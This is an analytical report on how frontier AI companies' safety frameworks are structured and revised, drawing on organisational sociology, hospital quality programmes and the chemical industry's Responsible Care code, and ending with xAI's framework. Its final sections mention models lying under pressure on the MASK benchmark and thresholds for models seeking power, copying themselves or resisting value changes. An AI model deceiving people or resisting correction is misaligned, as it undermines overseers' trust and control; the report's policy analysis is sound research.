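# Stability and Change in the Safety Frameworks of Frontier AI Companies

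## What safety frameworks are, and four explanations for why they change

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will test its frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, for severe risks, and what it will do if it finds them. These are risks that could kill many people or disable essential services, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework and xAI's the Risk Management Framework.

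METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the concept of safety frameworks in 2023, and the first company published one in September of that year. More companies adopted them after a pledge at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025. By then OpenAI was on its second version, Google DeepMind on its third, and Anthropic on version 2.2.

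Companies have revised their frameworks at very different rates. A company may revise its framework because it found that a test was useless, or because it found a promise burdensome to keep. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the documents contain and having some theory of why organisations adopt written policies and later change them.

### What a framework contains

METR sorted the contents of the twelve frameworks into nine elements. All twelve cover safeguards for released models, internal or external accountability, and a way of updating the framework itself. Eleven cover securing model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft. Capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release, and rules on when or how often to test each appear in nine frameworks. Eight contain conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to drawing out a model's full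 abilities during tests, and a test that fails to do this can make a dangerous model look safe.

Every company provided for changes to its framework, but METR found no conditions for halting development in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI.

A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards or further assessment. Companies derive thresholds from threat models, which are plausible routes from a model's abilities to a catastrophe. The most common threat models involve biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The second version of OpenAI's framework has two levels for each risk it tracks. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must have them during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

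Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are guarding against much the same event, but they define their thresholds differently, so a single model could cross one company's line and stay below another's. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the lower threshold for weapons of mass destruction is significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology also concerns novices, but measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's concerns the extra harm that actors with low to medium resources could do, compared with a world without generative AI. xAI and Magic, a coding start-up, rely heavily on benchmark scores, while Microsoft chose qualitative thresholds, saying they allow flexibility while the science of assessing these risks is young.

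An invented example shows how the parts fit together. Suppose a company publishes this rule:

> If volunteers with a biology degree complete a set of difficult laboratory tasks twice as often with our model as with a search engine, we will not release the model until outside testers have spent 200 hours trying and failing to defeat its safeguards. We will also not train a stronger model until those safeguards are ready. The board may change this rule and will publish its reasons.

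This is an if-then commitment, a promise that if a model reaches a threshold, stated safeguards will be in place before work continues. The threshold is the doubled success rate, the evaluation is the trial with volunteers, and the safeguards must survive 200 hours of attack. The second sentence is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment when the required safeguards are not ready. The last sentence covers governance and amendment, because it sets out who may change the rule and what the public will learn about it.

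The company could revise this rule in ways that a casual reader would miss. Raising "twice" to "five times" plainly loosens it. Comparing the new model with last year's AI models instead of a search engine also loosens it, because the new model offers less improvement over a good assistant. That change looks like a technical correction, and may be one. Replacing 200 hours of testing with "sufficient testing" could mean more testing or less. The company might add a competitor clause, which would let it change its safeguards according to what rivals do. It might also add a threshold for cyberattacks while softening this one, making the framework longer but weaker on biology.

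All of these are amendments, which change provisions of a framework but leave the rest in place. A replacement changes the framework's structure or central promise, as would happen if the company dropped the if-then form and promised a yearly risk report instead.

### Policies on paper and work in practice

Sociologists have long argued that a written policy may serve some purpose other than guiding the work. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, policies and programmes on paper) from what its people do all day. They argued that many organisations adopt a structure because society regards it as the mark of a properly run organisation. This earns them legitimacy, and investors, courts, employees and governments trust an organisation that has the expected departments and rules, whether or not the rules improve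 anything. In one of their examples, from workplace safety, a firm needs No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", to avoid a charge of negligence. The usual name for adopting a policy for the approval it brings, with little change in the work, is ceremonial adoption.

Such policies cause trouble inside the organisation because general rules fit particular jobs badly and following them costs money. Meyer and Rowan listed four partial solutions. An organisation can refuse the rule, cut itself off from outsiders, admit cynically that the rule does not fit, or promise reform. An organisation that promises to adopt a proper structure later concedes that its present one is inadequate, and this drawback bears on every new version of a safety framework.

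Meyer and Rowan thought the more stable solution was decoupling, in which an organisation keeps the rule on paper, lets staff do what the work seems to need, and avoids looking closely at the difference. They expected this most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product, as with schools and research units. Protection against catastrophe seems an extreme case, since nobody can observe the disaster that a safeguard prevented. Meyer and Rowan did not regard decoupling as fraud. People who believe in a policy often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse.

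The theory implies that a company that ignores its safety framework has little reason to revise it, because keeping it is little burden. A framework that stays the same for years may therefore never have constrained anyone. A revision, even one that loosens the text, may mean that somebody inside the company took the framework seriously enough to find it inconvenient.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), distinguished two kinds of decoupling. The first is a gap between policy and practice, as when the company in the example promises a trial with volunteers and never runs it. The second is a gap between means and ends, as when the company runs every trial on schedule but the laboratory tasks have little to do with making a weapon. An auditor can discover a skipped trial by asking for the records, but recognising a useless one takes scientific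 judgement. A company that discovers its trials are useless has a good reason to rewrite its framework.

A gap between policy and practice may also be unintentional. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (2012), Donal Crilly, Maurizio Zollo and Morten Hansen argued that this decoupling can come from confusion as well as evasion. Managers may be hiding something, or they may face conflicting demands and have no settled view of what the policy requires. In an AI company, the team responsible for a release date and the team responsible for testing could each interpret "sufficient testing" in good faith and arrive at different amounts. An outsider would see the same missed test in either case, so a broken commitment does not by itself establish bad faith.

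### Copying and fashion

Meyer and Rowan explained why one organisation might adopt a policy it does not need. Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why whole fields of organisations end up looking alike. In *The iron cage revisited* (reprinted as DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), they argued that managers who try to change their organisations make them more similar to one another. They called this isomorphism and identified three sources. Coercive isomorphism comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. Mimetic isomorphism comes from uncertainty, when managers who do not know what works copy those who seem to know. Normative isomorphism comes from professions, whose members train together, change employers and take their ideas of good practice with them.

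Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, retells one of the cases behind the theory. WNET, New York's public television station, relied on government money that the Reagan administration had cut, so it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It was also uncertain about its future, which makes copying other organisations attractive. Consultants advised the station, then a collection of small autonomous departments, to reorganise from the top down, and it ended up resembling other broadcasters.

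*The Iron Cage Revisited* (Powell, 2023), a lecture given forty years later, summarises the theory's conditions. If competition is fierce and eliminates poor performers, competition alone will make organisations in the same niche alike. Otherwise, they may still become alike if they belong to a well-structured field and at least one of three conditions holds: they face common regulation, success is ambiguous or unpredictable, or a profession is active among them. AI companies compete fiercely on what their models can do, but no market eliminates them for having safety frameworks that work poorly, and success in preventing rare disasters is very hard to recognise. Under Powell's conditions, one would expect these companies to copy each other's frameworks.

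Critics have also asked why organisations come to differ. Beckert (2010) objected that even scholars who emphasise divergence start from pressures toward similarity and treat difference as imperfect copying. Powell conceded much of this. The lecture left open what happens when the three pressures conflict, and noted that there is no equally developed theory of how established practices lose their standing. Safety frameworks raise both problems, because some companies have kept provisions that others dropped.

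Eric Abrahamson's *Management Fashion* (1996) offers an account of how practices go out of favour. It defines a management fashion as a "relatively transitory collective belief", spread by consultants, business media, business schools and gurus, that a technique is at the forefront of good management. Two expectations sustain the cycle of fashions: managers should use efficient means to important ends, and they should keep improving on those means. The second expectation makes any one technique short-lived, because managers won't seem to be making progress if everybody keeps believing in the same technique.

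Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. By one estimate, 90% of Fortune 500 companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of these adopters had abandoned them by 1987. The number of articles about quality circles rose until 1983 and had fallen back to its earlier level by 1986.

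Abrahamson acknowledged that a rise and fall of this shape does not prove that fashion was at work. A regulator might require a technique and then withdraw the requirement, or a technique might solve a real problem that later disappears. Managers also take up fashionable techniques to learn how to deal with real changes in technology and markets. Some readers overlooked this, and Abrahamson (1996) replied in *Management fashion, academic fashion, and enduring truths* that fashions deserve serious study precisely because psychology and social pressure are only part of them. Abrahamson (1991) had already argued in *Managerial Fads and Fashions* that the processes that spread efficient innovations may operate alongside others that spread inefficient ones.

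What people write about a technique doesn't reliably show what they have learned about it. In a later article with the same main title, *Management Fashion*, Abrahamson and Fairchild found that writing about a technique was enthusiastic and poorly reasoned while the technique was gaining popularity, and sober and qualified while it was losing it. They called this pattern "superstitious collective learning". A company can likewise satisfy the expectation of progress by publishing new versions of its safety framework, whether or not its models have become safer.

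### Four explanations for a revision

These theories, together with ordinary business motives, suggest four explanations for why a company might revise its framework. It may have learned something, it may be imitating others, it may have found the old text burdensome to keep, or a law may require the change. Each explanation should produce a different pattern in the record.

| Explanation | Timing | Direction | Published evidence |
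|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | After a test result, an incident or a new method | Stricter or looser, depending on the finding | The finding itself, in enough detail for outsiders to judge |
| Imitation | Soon after a prominent rival or expert body changes its text | Toward the wording that others use | References to peers or to best practice, with few results of the company's own |
| Commercial pressure | As a model nears a threshold, or after a rival's release | Looser in the provisions that would cause delay | Little, or general remarks about competition |
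| Legal duty | Close to the date when a law takes effect, and at several companies at once | Toward the items on the legal list | References to the law, or a separate compliance document |

The companies said in advance that they would revise their frameworks as they learned more. METR describes the provisions for updates as allowing for a better understanding of AI risks and better evaluations. Whether a revision loosens or tightens a framework is weak evidence about whether the company learned anything, because an honest company may learn that a threshold was too low or that a safeguard achieved nothing. Published evidence is a better guide, since a company that revised its framework in response to an experiment can usually describe the experiment, although it may have to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon.

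Imitation includes both copying rivals and being influenced by shared professional standards. Similarity alone is weak evidence of imitation, because companies with the same problem may arrive at the same answer independently. Similar wording is stronger evidence when it is unusual, or when the provision addresses a risk that the company's own models hardly present.

One would expect commercial pressure to loosen the rules that would delay a release, since a company that wants to ship a model next month gains nothing by weakening a rule about a risk the model does not pose. The same revision may make other provisions stricter without delaying the release, so a count of stricter and looser changes can mislead.

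Legal duty is narrower than what DiMaggio and Powell meant by coercion, which includes informal pressure from anyone an organisation depends on. Of the four explanations, it is the easiest to put a date on. California's Senate Bill 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore define a new tier, so growing capability forces revisions even if nobody has changed their mind.

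The four explanations can overlap. A revision often changes a dozen provisions, and each may have its own cause. One event can also give a company several reasons to revise. For example, when a model comes close to a threshold, the company may examine the wording closely for the first time and find both that it is vague and that applying it strictly would delay a release. The managers involved might not be able to say which discovery led to the change. Causes can also follow one another, as when one company loosens a clause under pressure, a second copies it, and a legislature then writes the looser version into law.

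Companies also influence governments. Meyer and Rowan noted that powerful organisations try to build their own procedures into society's rules, as car makers do when they influence legal standards for cars. AI companies had been publishing frameworks for two years before California required them. A company that revises its framework to match such a law may be conforming to a model it helped design.

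### Five questions to ask of each revision

The explanations overlap, so a company's announcement is seldom enough to determine which one applies. Asking the same five questions about each revision makes the cases comparable.

1. What reason did the company state? The stated reason may be true, and it commits the company to something that outsiders can check. If the company says a test was uninformative, it should be able to show what the test failed to detect.

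2. What happened in the preceding months? Relevant events include new test results, a rival's release or revised policy, a model close to a threshold, and a law about to take effect. Coming first does not make an event the cause, and companies may work on a revision for months before they publish it, so the most recent event is not always the important one.

3. Which provisions became stricter and which looser? Answering this means comparing the two texts clause by clause, including definitions and points of comparison. It also means looking for what disappeared, since a company has less reason to announce a deletion than an addition.

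4. What evidence did the company publish? A test report with methods and results supports the claim that the company learned something. A statement that its thinking has evolved is compatible with all four explanations.

5. What did the change cost or save the company? If the company in the invented example raised its threshold from "twice" to "five times" while its newest model stood at three times, the revision saved it 200 hours of outside testing and perhaps a delayed release. If the newest model stood at 1.1 times, the same edit saved it nothing that year, and commercial pressure becomes a less likely explanation. Outsiders often lack the figures to answer this question, because companies do not always publish how close a model came to the line.

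## Two earlier waves of adoption: hospital quality programmes and the chemical industry's safety code

AI safety frameworks are few and new, and outsiders can seldom see what they cost or achieve. Two earlier waves of voluntary adoption are much better documented. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many American hospitals adopted total quality management (TQM), a system for reducing errors and improving performance. In the same period, American chemical makers adopted a common safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. In both cases, researchers could identify the adopters and look for effects on efficiency, reputation, pollution or accidents.

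### The two-stage model

Much of this research starts from *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), in which Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker studied how American cities adopted civil service rules between 1880 and 1935. Under the older patronage system, politicians gave city jobs to their supporters and could fire them at will. Civil service rules required competitive exams and protected employees from being fired for political reasons.

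Tolbert and Zucker found that until about 1915, the characteristics of cities that were free to choose helped to predict whether they would adopt civil service rules. Larger cities, and cities with a larger middle class, tended to adopt them first, which suggests that they were dealing with problems of their own. Later, these characteristics stopped predicting adoption. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that civil service had become the accepted way to run a city, and that late adopters were conforming to that norm. Cities in states that required civil service adopted it quickly whatever their circumstances.

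In this two-stage model, early adopters want a practice for what it does, and late adopters want it for the approval it brings. The model makes it easy to assume that any late adoption is ceremonial. Anyone who assumed this about AI companies would trust the first few safety frameworks and discount the later ones.

The evidence for the second stage is weaker than for the first. Tolbert and Zucker found that the practical reasons they could measure no longer explained which cities adopted in the later period, and they attributed the remainder to legitimacy. They did not observe those cities seeking approval. *What Bandwagons Bring* (Staw and Epstein, 2000) reports the sociologist Richard Scott's criticism that most such research had shown the absence of technical motives more clearly than the presence of social ones.

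*Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?*, a later analysis of 252 cities from 1900 to 1940, links the timing of reform to local and state politics. The factors include how cities elected their councils, how long officials served, the share of foreign-born residents, and whether the state had its own merit system. Some cities that seem to have followed a norm may have had political reasons to act when they did, and a study that measured other things could miss those reasons.

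### Quality management in hospitals

Hospitals allowed a more direct test because researchers could look at what each one did after adopting total quality management (TQM). *Customization Or Conformity?* (Westphal, Gulati and Shortell, 1997) combined survey answers with archival records for more than 2,700 American hospitals. TQM suited the study because it is a loose set of practices, so two hospitals can both claim to have it while doing quite different things.

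Their central measure was conformity, or how closely a hospital's quality practices matched the pattern other adopters had established. Suppose most hospitals with TQM trained all their staff in quality methods, set up project teams and surveyed their patients. A hospital that did the same would score high, while one that skipped the general training and concentrated on tracking infections after surgery would score low, even if it put in as much effort and its programme did more for its patients.

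Westphal and colleagues found that early adopters customised their quality practices and gained efficiency, while later adopters gained legitimacy by adopting the standard form. They measured legitimacy by the ratings of a national accreditation organisation, whereas the study of cities had not been able to measure it.

AcaWiki, a wiki of academic summaries, lists the study's five hypotheses in *Customization or conformity?*. The researchers expected later adopters to conform more, and expected conforming hospitals to be more legitimate but less efficient. They also expected an early adopter to conform less if it had more partners with TQM, presumably because the partners could pass on experience that helped it adapt the programme. They expected more such partners to make a late adopter conform more, because the partners now passed on a template. AcaWiki reports strong support for this framework.

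The point about connections applies to AI companies too. Contact between two safety teams might help each design better tests for its own models, or it might lead both companies to adopt a standard document. Evidence that the teams talked would not show which had happened.

The efficiency result may have another explanation. Hospitals with the most waste had the most to gain from TQM, so they would probably adopt it early and save more. An already well-run hospital might adopt it later, sincerely, and save little. Staw and Epstein point out that hospitals depend on accreditation and have little choice but to follow accepted practice, which complicates the legitimacy result too. Some late adopters may have been avoiding a penalty rather than seeking esteem.

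### What large companies gained from quality programmes

Staw and Epstein asked whether companies without an accreditor to satisfy would also benefit from looking up to date. They examined the use of three popular techniques (quality programmes, work teams and employee empowerment) at 100 of the largest American industrial corporations, from 25 industries.

They measured each company's link with these techniques in three ways. The first was exposure, the number of press articles that mentioned the company together with the techniques, adjusted for the company's size. The second was focus, the share of all articles about the company that mentioned them. A company can raise its exposure with a publicity campaign, but a high focus score means giving up coverage of other things, such as new products. The third was whether the company had put TQM into practice, according to earlier research by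 George Easton and Sherry Jarrell.

To compile that record, Easton and Jarrell approached 207 companies that they believed had TQM, based on annual reports, job titles and quality awards. Seventeen turned out not to have it and 14 declined to take part. Easton, a former senior examiner for a national quality award, then interviewed a manager at each of the remaining 176. The pair dropped 53 of these companies, about 30%, because their TQM efforts were inadequate. Decoupling of policy from practice was therefore common even among companies with a public reputation for quality management, though most of the companies interviewed had made a serious attempt.

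Staw and Epstein found no sign that the techniques improved financial performance. They combined returns on sales, assets and equity into one score, and none of their three measures of a company's link to the techniques predicted a change in that score over three, four or five years. Over a single year, companies whose press coverage concentrated on the techniques did slightly worse.

Implementing TQM did improve companies' reputations. Staw and Epstein measured reputation using *Fortune* magazine's annual survey of admired companies, in which executives and financial analysts rate the large companies in industries they know. After allowing for size, financial performance and earlier reputation, companies that had implemented TQM scored about 0.35 points higher in 1995. The average score was 6.67 and the standard deviation was 0.88, so the gain was about two-fifths of a standard deviation.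 Press exposure and implementation each improved reputation, even after allowing for the other.

The raters gave companies linked with the techniques higher scores for innovation and quality of management, but not for financial soundness or use of assets, where they had figures to consult. Protection against catastrophe is as hard to verify as innovation or quality of management, so a company may be able to earn a reputation for it by publishing the right document.

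Chief executives received higher salaries and bonuses when the press linked their companies with the techniques, and these rose more between 1991 and 1995 at companies that had implemented TQM. The company's financial performance had little effect on salaries and bonuses. Long-term pay, such as stock options, was unrelated to the techniques. Staw and Epstein suggest that this is because long-term plans usually tie pay to performance, whereas a board can use a bonus to show confidence in its chief executive.

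A similar pattern appeared later with computer systems. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* describes a study of 109 companies and eight once-fashionable innovations, such as data warehouses and knowledge management. Companies that the press mentioned more often alongside an innovation that was gaining popularity scored higher for reputation in *Fortune*'s list.

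The quality programmes may still have helped. Staw and Epstein acknowledge that a benefit might have appeared in measures closer to the work, such as defects or customer satisfaction, or in single plants rather than whole corporations. They also cite evidence that American products had improved and that the gap with Japanese goods had narrowed. If every manufacturer improves at once, a comparison among them will miss much of the gain. The findings do show that approval can come without measurable results, and that the executives who decide what to adopt can receive some of it.

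### Does late adoption mean ceremonial adoption?

Mark Kennedy and Peer Fiss returned to the hospitals in *Institutionalization, Framing, and Diffusion* (2009) and challenged the two-stage model's basic assumption that efficiency and legitimacy are alternatives, so that the more an organisation adopts for one reason, the less it adopts for the other. They argued that the two motives usually go together. A hospital that makes fewer mistakes saves money and also looks better to doctors, patients and accreditors, and its managers have no reason to want only one of these.

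They found both economic and social motives among early and late adopters. Early adopters tended to see the decision as an opportunity to gain money and standing, while late adopters tended to see a threat and wanted to avoid losing both to hospitals that had already adopted.

The date when a hospital adopted TQM does not by itself show whether its effort was sincere. A hospital that adopts in the last third of the wave may have neighbours that have cut their costs, an insurer that has begun to ask about quality, and an accreditor due to visit next year. Its managers feel social pressure, but they also have a financial problem that only a working programme might solve, so their effort could be sincere or empty. An early adopter is no easier to judge, since it may have wanted the prestige of going first.

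We therefore cannot infer that an organisation's adoption is ceremonial because it came late. The timing may reflect the circumstances in which the organisation decided, and perhaps whether it was hoping for gains or fearing losses, but it is little guide to whether the organisation will do the work. The finding that late hospitals followed the standard pattern more closely can still hold, because it is based on what hospitals did rather than on assumptions about their motives. But following the standard pattern does not make adoption ceremonial either. A newcomer with little experience may be wise to copy a method that others have tested, and outsiders can compare companies more easily when they all use the same tests.

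The date of an AI company's first framework is therefore a poor guide to how sincere the framework is, and so is the timing of a revision published soon after a rival's. Better evidence would be whether the company adapted its tests to its own models, ran them, and ever changed what it did because of a result. Easton needed interviews to tell serious programmes from those that only had a reputation for being serious, and a reader who has only the published framework lacks that kind of evidence.

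### Responsible Care

TQM promised to benefit the hospitals and companies that adopted it, whereas a safety framework mostly protects other people. The chemical industry's safety code is a closer parallel in this respect. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a toxic gas that killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant, but the disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted a code called Responsible Care, which Canadian producers had started a few years earlier, and required its members to take part.

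Members accepted codes of practice on pollution prevention, emergency planning and process safety (preventing fires, explosions and leaks). Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association. For more than a decade the programme did not require an outside audit.

Congress had also responded to Bhopal with a 1986 law that required factories to report annually how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. The Environmental Protection Agency published the figures. The law covered both members and non-members of the association, so researchers could compare the two groups without relying on the association's claims.

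In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety code, with non-members. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity, and compared them with emissions from plants of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members, but this does not show that the programme failed, since it may do the most good where the problem is worst. King and Lenox therefore looked at the rate of improvement, and found no evidence that Responsible Care increased it and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

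Their explanation was opportunism. The public finds it hard to tell chemical companies apart, so every member benefits from the programme's reputation whether or not it does the work. A company with high emissions has the most to gain from that reputation, and it can leave the expense to others as long as nobody punishes it. King and Lenox concluded that it is hard for an industry to maintain effective self-regulation without explicit sanctions.

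Companies chose whether to join, so the members in their comparison may have differed from the rest in ways that also slowed their progress. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013). They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and used an instrumental-variable method to separate the effect of membership from the effects of those differences. This method relies on a factor that influences whether a company joins, and its result is reliable only if that factor affects pollution in no other way.

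They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants of non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of that decline. Members' plants may still have become cleaner over time, but they polluted more than they would have if their owners had stayed outside the programme.

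Two studies using different methods found that the self-assessed programme did not reduce pollution and may have increased it. The same two researchers, however, found that it reduced accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran examined 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2005, again allowing for the fact that companies chose to join. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants per year, a reduction of 69.3%, which implies that the rate fell from about 4.3 to about 1.3.

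A likely reason the same programme made pollution worse and accidents rarer is that companies bear more of the harm from accidents. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and stops production, so a code that teaches better process safety helps the company do what is already in its interest. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours, and the company does not recover the money it spends on cutting them. If this is right, a voluntary code works best where the adopter bears much of the loss, and the best test of an AI company's framework is a provision that protects outsiders at the company's own expense, such as a delay to a profitable release.

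The accident result also makes it harder to treat Responsible Care as a simple warning about self-regulation. AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent disasters, which are more like explosions than steady emissions. But when a chemical plant explodes, its owner suffers some of the loss, and the accident can usually be traced to that company. If somebody used an AI model to help make a weapon, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company that built the model, and investigators might struggle to identify which company's model was used.

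The association, which renamed itself the American Chemistry Council in 2000, later replaced self-assessment with certification by outside auditors. Members had to obtain their first certificates in the mid-2000s. The pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so they cover only the earlier programme, and the accident study ends in 2005, as certification was being introduced. Their estimates cannot be applied to the certified version.

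Certification addresses part of the problem that King and Lenox described. An auditor who visits a plant can discover that the company never carried out the procedures it reported, and the risk of losing its certificate gives the company a reason to comply. But auditors certify a management system, checking whether the company sets goals, assigns responsibility, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. A plant could do all of this well and still set modest goals for its emissions. Testing whether certification reduced pollution would require again comparing the quantities released by members and non-members, before and after the change.

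### How far the comparison goes

The most obvious difference is the number of organisations. With 2,700 hospitals, a researcher can compare early with late adopters while controlling for other differences between them. The twelve AI companies that METR counted differ in size, age, products and leadership, and any of these could explain a difference in their policies. Statistical methods are of little use with so few cases, so an account of the frameworks has to rest on the wording of each text, the order of events, and what people inside the companies said and did.

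With only twelve frameworks to study, an outsider can read each one closely and follow each company's announcements from month to month, which nobody could have done for every hospital. Free riding should also be easier to notice, because journalists and researchers watch each of the leading AI companies individually, while a chemical company with a handful of plants could go unnoticed among hundreds of others.

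Measuring outcomes is a deeper problem. Chemical plants report their emissions every year, and their accidents were common enough to count. At four per 100 plants, 3,000 plants would have about 120 accidents a year. Nobody can count AI catastrophes this way, and their absence is very weak evidence that the frameworks work. Suppose that each of twelve companies had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and that good frameworks would halve this to 0.5%. The chance of no catastrophe in five years would be about 55% without the frameworks and 74% with them, so that outcome is only about 1.35 times as likely if the frameworks work as if they do nothing. These probabilities are invented, but any risk that is small and worth worrying about gives a similar result.

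Researchers who study AI companies therefore have to measure something earlier in the chain, such as whether a company ran its tests, how long its safeguards resisted attack, or how often its models misbehaved in trials. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Responsible Care, for example, would have seemed a failure if judged by emissions alone but a success if judged by accidents.

Most of these studies explain why an organisation adopted a programme and what followed. They treat the programme as largely unchanged from year to year, or at most record how far each adopter departed from the common pattern. AI companies, by contrast, have kept their frameworks but rewritten them, sometimes more than once in a year. An AI company can remove a central promise and still have a framework of the same name, so the change can be less visible than a hospital dropping quality management.

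## The 2024 Seoul pledge and xAI's framework

Anthropic took up METR's idea and published the first safety framework in September 2023, when no company had promised to publish one. In May 2024, sixteen companies pledged to the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework.

### The pledge and who kept it

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, mostly online, and the British government published the pledge on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, as well as companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia such as Mistral AI, G42, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai. Meta and xAI also signed. The pledge's deadline was 10 February 2025, when the next summit was due in France. Four more companies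 joined later.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the original sixteen companies nine days after the deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. The ten included xAI, which had published a draft on the day of the deadline. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

METR surveyed three frameworks in August 2024 and twelve in December 2025. Ten of those twelve came from the original sixteen signatories, and the other two from Magic and the chip maker NVIDIA. IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had all signed in Seoul but were not on METR's list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The pledge led to clearly more frameworks, but more than a third of the original signatories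 were still missing from METR's list well after the deadline.

### What the frameworks have in common

Sorting the nine elements in METR's survey by company shows how the early adopters compare with the later ones.

| Company | Elements present | Elements METR did not find |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 9 | None |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Conditions for halting development |
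| Magic | 7 | Conditions for halting release; drawing out full abilities in tests |
| xAI | 6 | Conditions for halting development; drawing out full abilities; timing of tests |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds; security of model weights; conditions for halting development; drawing out full abilities |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds; conditions for halting release; drawing out full abilities; timing of tests |
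| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds; conditions for halting release and development; drawing out full abilities; timing of tests |

Under the two-stage model, late adopters should follow the standard form most closely. Meta, Microsoft and G42 did, but the other six omitted parts of it, mostly those that could delay a release or make a test harder to pass. Cohere and NVIDIA also departed from the standard list of dangers. Cohere's framework covers insecure code and illegal discrimination, which may matter more to its customers than biological weapons do.

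A framework can contain all nine elements and still be weak. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. But it defines its thresholds by whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and a model that gives no more help than a rival's existing product would presumably not qualify. Microsoft grades models from low to critical, and its "High" level for weapons includes meaningfully helping someone with a scientific education make a known weapon. Amazon says that when a model crosses a threshold, the development team will apply "appropriate safeguards", which leaves open what those are.

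### xAI's first drafts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, wrote numerical rules into its framework and publishes test scores, so outsiders can check whether it followed them. That makes it a good case for testing whether a company that published to meet a deadline had adopted its framework only for show.

The *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* that xAI (2025) published on 10 February applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it did not constrain any model that xAI was selling or building. Most of its thresholds were written as "X%", followed by an example. For a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge, the example was 65%, and the draft noted that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had scored 82.2%. If xAI had adopted such figures, its safeguards would have had to lower Grok's score to well below those of older models.

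In the draft, xAI promised an updated version within three months. Ten days later it issued another draft with the same placeholders (xAI, 2025). In July the company released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that usually accompanies a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

The full framework that xAI (2025) published on 20 August was stricter in some ways. It covered xAI's current models and set two definite rules for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to lie less than half the time on a test called MASK.

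In other ways the new version was looser. The draft had listed eleven provisional thresholds, but only the one for MASK became a rule. Four of the others concerned whether a model valued gaining power, spreading copies of itself, or keeping its values from being changed. xAI said it planned to add more thresholds. It also weakened its promises about emergencies. In February it wrote that it "would" temporarily shut down a system if running it made a catastrophe materially and unjustifiably more likely, but in August it changed "would" to "may".

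### The MASK rule and the coding model

MASK measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Suppose a model is playing a company's press officer, and a journalist asks whether the company's product has ever failed a safety test. The testers record the answer, ask the model separately and neutrally what it believes, and compare the two. The answer counts as a lie if the model denies the failure to the journalist while consistently believing that it happened, but a false answer that comes from a mistaken belief does not count.

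The limit of one in two was lenient. In early 2025, *The MASK Benchmark* found that models lied in 20% to 60% of cases under pressure, so many existing models would have passed. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the safety practices of AI companies, objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that compliance would provide little evidence of safety. It considered MASK almost irrelevant to the danger of a model acting catastrophically against its developers' wishes. A model that lies when assigned a dishonest role may be quite different from one that deceives its developers for its own purposes.

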